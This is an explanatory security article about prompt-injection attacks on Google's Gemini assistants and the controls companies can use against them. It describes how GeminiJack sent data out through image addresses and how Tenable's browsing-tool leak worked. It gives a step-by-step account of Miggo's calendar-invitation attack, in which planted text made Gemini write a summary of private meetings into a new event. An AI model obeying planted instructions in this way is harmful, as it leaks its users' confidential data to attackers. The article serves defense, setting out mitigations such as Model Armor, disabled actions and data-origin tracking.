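Google can explain a fix in some detail without giving attackers much help, as it did in its bulletin of 6 December 2024. The flaw closely resembled GeminiJack's last step: someone inside a company's protected network could put sensitive data into the address of a media file and have Google's AI service send it outside the network. Google described the method and assigned it CVE-2024-12236. It also explained that the service now returns an error when a request contains such an address and the customer has turned on a particular network protection,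 and that other uses were unaffected. Customers without that protection could therefore tell that the new restriction did not apply to them, which they could not have learned from a statement that Google had mitigated the problem.

A company deciding whether to connect its mail needs to know whether outside images are blocked or whether it is relying on the model to ignore planted text. To work out whether it lost data in 2025, it also needs to know when the exposure ended and which sources were affected. For the misrouted responses, Google gave the time of each repair to the minute. In its August 2025 bulletin on a flaw in Dataform, another data tool, Google said it had found no evidence of exploitation. For GeminiJack, it has not published repair dates or the result of any search for past attacks.

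Statements to journalists are a poor substitute for Google's bulletins, because an administrator can subscribe to the bulletins but may never see a particular news article. Google gave SecurityWeek a statement about GeminiJack. It gave another for Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), about a flaw that the security company Varonis found in November 2025 and Google patched in June 2026.

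Google's strongest case for secrecy covers its classifiers and the wording of its instructions to the model. It has only a weak case for withholding when it made the repair, which sources were affected and whether Gemini Enterprise now blocks outside images. Google had already published whether its Workspace assistant and the Gemini app block them, so it evidently did not consider that information too dangerous to share.

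## What stays exposed and what administrators can restrict

Blocking images from outside servers would close the route GeminiJack used to send data out, but an attacker whose instructions reach the model can look for another. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports a leak in which a prompt could make Gemini's browsing tool open a web address containing the user's saved information and location. Opening the address sent both to the attacker, without any image in the answer.

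Tenable did not test Gemini Enterprise. But since July 2025, employees have been able to paste a public web address into its chat box and ask about the page, according to Google Cloud's release notes. A similar leak might work there if the model can also open addresses it has written itself, but the release notes don't make clear whether it can.

### A calendar invitation that made Gemini create an event

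The security company Miggo published an attack that needed no outside server at all. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) dates Miggo's report to 19 January 2026. The target was Gemini as an assistant for Google Calendar, not Gemini Enterprise. Going by the passages that Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes, it ran like this:

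1. Planting. The researchers sent the target a calendar invitation. Its text told Gemini to summarize all of the target's meetings on a certain day, including private ones, write the summary into the description of a new event, and reply that the time was free.
2. A routine question. The target asked Gemini something like whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini read the relevant calendar entries to find out, and the planted invitation was among them.
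3. Writing. Gemini created the event, put the summary in it and told the target that the slot was free.
4. Collection. The attacker opened the new event and read the summary.

The last step worked only if the attacker could see the new event on the target's calendar. Miggo wrote that this was the case "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Colleagues can often see one another's calendars, so the attacker could be someone inside the company or someone using a hacked account. A stranger would normally need an invitation to the event, and it is unclear from the coverage whether Miggo's instructions added one.

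SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and addressed the flaw. It describes the attack as needing no user interaction, but the target had to ask a question.

An image filter, a content security policy or an outbound allowlist on the company's network would not have stopped this attack, because the data moved within Google Calendar and the attacker read it there. Google asks users to confirm before Gemini deletes a calendar event, but in Miggo's test, Gemini evidently created one without confirmation. A new event is usually harmless, but it becomes a leak if it contains private data and the wrong person can read it.

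### Flaws in Gemini Enterprise and flaws in its neighbors

Google's two 2026 security notices about Gemini Enterprise itself cover predictable storage names and exposed programming interfaces, not prompt injection. Varonis reported a flaw in another Google product, Dialogflow CX, which companies use to build chatbots. SC Media's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX vulnerability allowed AI agent hijacking* (2026) explains that someone with basic permissions could insert malicious code into one chatbot. All the chatbots in a project ran such code in the same environment, so the attacker could potentially control the others too, read chat logs and steal credentials. Google patched the flaw between April and June 2026.

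That is a conventional software flaw, and the attacker needed an account with some access. It still matters to some Gemini Enterprise customers because administrators can make Dialogflow chatbots available to employees inside the app. An employee who typed company information into one of these chatbots might have exposed it through a flaw in a product they didn't know they were using.

### Ways out through email, calendars and shared files

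Gemini Enterprise can do what the Calendar assistant did in Miggo's test, and more, through features Google calls actions. The first actions, released in July 2025, let the assistant send email through Gmail and create events in Google Calendar. On 12 December 2025, four days after Noma published GeminiJack, Google added actions for Microsoft Outlook, SharePoint and OneDrive, among others.

The table draws on the dated lists in Google Cloud's *Connect a third-party data source* and in its instructions for Google Cloud's own sources. The information about approval comes from Google's user guide.

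| Service | What the assistant can do | Approval that Google describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Send an email | The employee can edit a draft and clicks Send |
| Google Calendar | Create an event and invite people | The employee can edit a draft and clicks Send |
| Google Chat | Create a space or reply to a thread (May 2026) | Not specified |
| Microsoft Outlook | Send an email (December 2025) or forward one (September 2026) | Not specified |
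| Microsoft Teams | Send a message to a chat or channel (December 2025) | Not specified |
| OneDrive and SharePoint | Share files and folders with chosen people (September 2026) | Not specified |
| Asana, a project planner | Create tasks (June 2026) | None |

Some of these actions could send out far more data than an image address can. Since March 2026 the assistant has been able to attach files to a Gmail message, so the limit of about a thousand words per address would not apply. Sharing a SharePoint site is more serious, because one action could give an outsider continuing access to everything on it without copying any files.

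Google Cloud's *Extend the assistant with actions* describes the approval step for Gmail and Calendar. The employee first authorizes the assistant to act in the service, then reviews each draft before sending it. In its 2025 documentation, Google Cloud stated as a general rule that the assistant acts "with confirmation from the user". That may still hold for Chat and Microsoft 365, but it no longer holds for Asana, where Google says the assistant creates tasks without a preview or a request for confirmation.

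Approval would probably have stopped a version of GeminiJack that sent data out by email. An employee who asked for budgets and was shown a draft email to a stranger would have good reason to be suspicious. Approval works less well when the employee did ask for an email. The planted text could then add a blind-copy recipient or an extra paragraph to the draft, and someone who approves twenty drafts a day may not read each one closely.

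Automation weakens this protection further. In December 2025, Google began letting employees schedule their own agents, which would pause for approval before any action that involved other people. In September 2026, it made a broader tool for automated workflows available to all customers. Google Cloud's *Use connector actions* says these workflows can send and answer Gmail messages and create calendar events, but doesn't specify which steps require a person's approval. GeminiJack needed its victim only to run a search, and a workflow that summarizes new mail every morning would remove that requirement too.

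Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google's own security consultancy, warns that a single poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent against the organization that runs it.

### Keeping planted text away from valuable data

Administrators can limit what a planted item reaches, but they can't retrain the model or change how Google displays its answers. Google's setup instructions include no tests of these controls against an attack like GeminiJack, so the case for them rests mainly on how they work. That case is fairly good for the controls in this group, because ordinary software enforces them regardless of how the planted text is worded.

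The earliest restriction administrators can apply is to leave a source unconnected. Attackers then can't plant instructions in it for Gemini Enterprise to retrieve or use Gemini Enterprise to steal its data, but employees can't search it there either. Gmail is the hardest source to decide on because anyone can send mail to it and it holds years of correspondence, but for many employees it is also the source most worth searching.

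Google lists 19 generally available connectors for adding data sources and over 100 in preview. Since 7 July 2026, a company has been able to set a policy on which outside sources its administrators may add. According to Google Workspace's *Control access to Gemini Enterprise agents*, Workspace administrators can separately block Gemini Enterprise agents from Workspace data, although the default allows access.

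Administrators can also leave the cross-domain setting for Drive off, which should keep files owned by outsiders out of the search results. Employees then can't search documents that clients or suppliers own and have shared with them.

Filters give administrators more precise control. During 2026, Google introduced filters that include or exclude particular SharePoint sites, OneDrive folders, Google Chat content and Google Sites. An administrator could exclude a site where suppliers upload files, or one that holds acquisition plans. In June, Google previewed a version in which the SharePoint and OneDrive filters also apply to actions, so attempts to change anything outside the permitted area fail. A filter that admitted only email from inside the company would be the most useful against GeminiJack, but the release notes do not list one for Gmail.

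Companies can also put the sources that outsiders can write to in one app and their most valuable internal sources in another. A planted email then can't trigger a search of the finance files, even if the same employee uses both apps. Administrators have been able to decide who may use each app since 2 February 2026, and to set permissions on individual apps and data stores since 28 September, but permissions alone would not have stopped GeminiJack.

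By the earlier count, splitting six sources evenly between two apps halves the combinations an attacker can use, from 36 to 18 (9 per app). But employees must then know which app to use, and neither app can answer a question that needs both an email and a finance file.

### Screening what the model reads and writes

Two other controls examine the text itself. According to Google Cloud, an administrator who connects Drive can attach a Sensitive Data Protection policy, which inspects the data Gemini Enterprise retrieves and can de-identify it by removing or masking details such as names and card numbers. On 31 August 2026, Google released content policies that can stop an app from showing sensitive material to its users.

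These policies reduce what an attacker can steal, but they don't affect the planted instructions. Like data loss prevention tools, they work best on information with a fixed format. They also apply to the employee, so the assistant may withhold numbers that a payroll clerk needs.

Administrators can turn on Model Armor, a filter that Google advertises as protection against prompt injection. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise* says the filter screens what employees type and what the assistant answers. It screens documents and images only when an employee uploads them. Google does not list passages retrieved from data stores among the things the filter covers.

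| Text in the budget search | Does Model Armor screen it? | What it could find |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Yes | Nothing, because the request is harmless |
| The finance department's budget | Apparently not | |
| The planted document | Apparently not | |
| The answer with the image tag | Yes, if the administrator has set this up | Sensitive data or a malicious address |

The filter would therefore miss the attacker's instructions as they enter the agent's context. Sasi Levi of Noma told SC Media that effective detection has to inspect everything that enters that context, including retrieved data and tool output. Noma has a commercial interest in this view, but the view follows from how the attack worked. Google may check retrieved text with its own classifiers, but these would be separate from Model Armor.

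Model Armor has a better chance of catching the attack in the assistant's answer. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* recommends separate rules for prompts and responses, with the response rules aimed partly at leaked data and malicious addresses. Google advises against using the prompt injection filter on responses because it can raise false alarms and slow the assistant down. The leak and address filters might have caught GeminiJack's image tag, but only if they recognized the stolen text as sensitive or the address as dangerous. A filter that relied on a list of known malicious sites would miss a server the attacker had just set up.

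Model Armor lets violations through in "Inspect only" mode. An administrator can also choose to let messages through unscreened when the service is down, instead of blocking everyone. The filter does not cover custom agents that a company has added to the app, including Dialogflow chatbots. It can't mask part of an answer, so a false alarm blocks the whole response. It is free with every edition and probably worth turning on for responses, but a company should not count on it to detect planted text, and Google gives no detection rate in its instructions.

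### Closing exits and keeping records

Administrators can disable individual actions for each data store, according to Google Cloud's *Manage actions*. This is a strong control over the routes in the earlier table, because a tricked model can't use an action that the app doesn't offer. A company could leave search on and turn off sending, sharing and creating events. Employees would then have to copy the assistant's text into an email themselves, a minor inconvenience compared with the benefit of blocking the route Miggo used to get data out.

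Turning actions off may be more dependable than relying on what employees authorize. According to Google Cloud, users who authorize the Google Calendar connector grant permission to create, update and delete events as well as read them. Someone who only wants to search a calendar therefore seems to give the assistant permission to change it.

Since 7 July 2026, Google has let companies limit outbound traffic by listing the internet domains that their data stores may connect to. This could stop a connector from contacting an unknown server. In GeminiJack, however, the request came from the employee's browser, which these limits don't appear to govern. They matter more for companies that connect custom servers through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside tools. The main drawback is that someone has to keep the list of permitted domains current.

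Audit logs stop nothing, but they may reveal an attack afterwards. Since 4 February 2026, administrators have been able to see employees' queries and the assistant's responses in Google's logging service. From August, companies could also trace the tools that the assistant called while answering. Three patterns would be worth looking for:

- an answer containing an image address on an unfamiliar server, especially a long one;
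- a search for API keys or acquisitions after a question about something else;
- similar unexpected searches by several employees within a few days.

It is unclear whether the response log keeps an image tag that Google's page removes before display. If it does, the logs could also show failed attempts. But the logs contain confidential questions and answers, so they need protection too. Google advises against one way of logging Model Armor's activity because it could expose such data to anyone with permission to read private logs.

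Google released the query and response logs about three months after fixing GeminiJack, so they also would not help a company find out whether someone had used the flaw against it in 2025.

### Designs that still work when the model is fooled

All of these controls either limit the assistant or try to detect an attack. Another approach is to assume that planted text will sometimes fool the model, and have ordinary software track where each piece of data came from and restrict how it can be used. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, recommends tracking the origin of data in this way, according to Security Boulevard.

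CaMeL, the 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known example. One model reads only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model, which can't use any tools, extracts the information the plan requires from the untrusted text. Ordinary software carries out the plan, records where each value came from, and checks every action against a set of rules before running it. FIDES, which Microsoft researchers published the same year, also labels data by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks those labels before an agent uses a tool.

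The confidentiality part can be written as a short rule. Let *R*(*x*) be the set of people who may read item *x*. A text based on several items may go only to people who could read all of them:

*R*(text) = *R*(*x*₁) ∩ *R*(*x*₂) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₖ).

The software allows an action only if everyone who would receive the text belongs to that set. Suppose the budget search returns these three items:

| Item | Who may read it |
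|---|---|
| Finance department's budget | The employee and the finance department |
| Email asking managers for figures | The employee and the other managers |
| Planted document | The employee and the attacker |

If no other manager works in finance, only the employee may read all three. The assistant can show the employee the answer, but the software blocks any of it from being put into a request to the attacker's server. The same rule covers Miggo's attack, because not everyone who can see the new event may read the private meetings. The rule doesn't depend on detecting the attack, so it gives the same result for planted text unlike any that a classifier was trained on.

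This also reduces the conflict between security and letting an assistant search in several steps. The planted text might still cause the model to search for "acquisition", but that does little harm if the results can go only to the employee. The software makes its check when data is about to leave, because that is when the harm would occur. For GeminiJack, the check would have to cover the text of the answer as well as the assistant's tools, since the browser loaded an address in the answer.

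The system also stops some legitimate work. If the employee asks the assistant to send a budget summary to an outside auditor who was not on the original list of readers, the system has to refuse or ask. A plan made in advance can handle "find the founding date, then search for revenue since that date", where only a value is missing, but not "do whatever my manager's email asks", where the untrusted text determines the steps. A company could make exceptions for such requests, but each one gives planted text more influence.

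The rule also depends on accurate permissions. If someone has shared the acquisition file with the whole company, the software will let the assistant send it to any colleague, including one whose account an attacker controls. The rule doesn't keep false information out of answers either, so planted text could still give the employee the wrong budget figure.

Google has not announced CaMeL, FIDES or a similar design for the Gemini Enterprise assistant in its release notes up to 22 October 2026, though it could be using one without saying so. Its developer platform has a related check on tool calls, but that check relies on a judgment about the user's intent, whereas the rule above compares two lists of people. Scheduled agents pause before any action that involves others, which is a rough version of the same idea but without any record of where the data came from.

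### The budget search with three controls in place

Suppose a company connects Drive to a finance app, and Gmail and Calendar to a separate mail app. It excludes outsiders' files from both apps and turns off all actions that send, share or create anything. The attacker plants the same text about budgets as before.

| Where the planted text is | Where the employee asks about budgets | What happens |
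|---|---|---|
| A Doc the attacker owns | Finance app | The attack stops at retrieval, because the app leaves out the file |
| An email or invitation | Finance app | The attack stops at retrieval, because the app does not search mail or calendars |
| An email or invitation | Mail app | The model reads the instructions and can search mail and calendars, but not Drive |
| A company Doc that an outsider can edit | Finance app | The model reads the instructions and can search Drive, but not mail or calendars |

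In the last two cases, the model can't email the data or put it in a new event because the company has disabled those actions. An image request would be the obvious remaining way to send the data out, and none of these controls turns off external images. The company would depend on Google's fix, or on Model Armor recognizing the data or the address in the answer.

How much the split helps depends on where employees ask their questions. Suppose the attacker emails 200 employees, and each would have had a 1% chance per week of retrieving the email when everything was in one app. If four fifths of those searches now take place in the finance app, the weekly chance falls to 0.2%. Over four weeks, the chance that at least one person retrieves the email is

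1 − 0.998^800 ≈ 80%,

down from over 99.9%. The average number of people who do so falls from about eight to 1.6. The company would still probably have at least one employee whose assistant read the attacker's instructions, but there would be far fewer of them, and those instructions could not reach the files in Drive.
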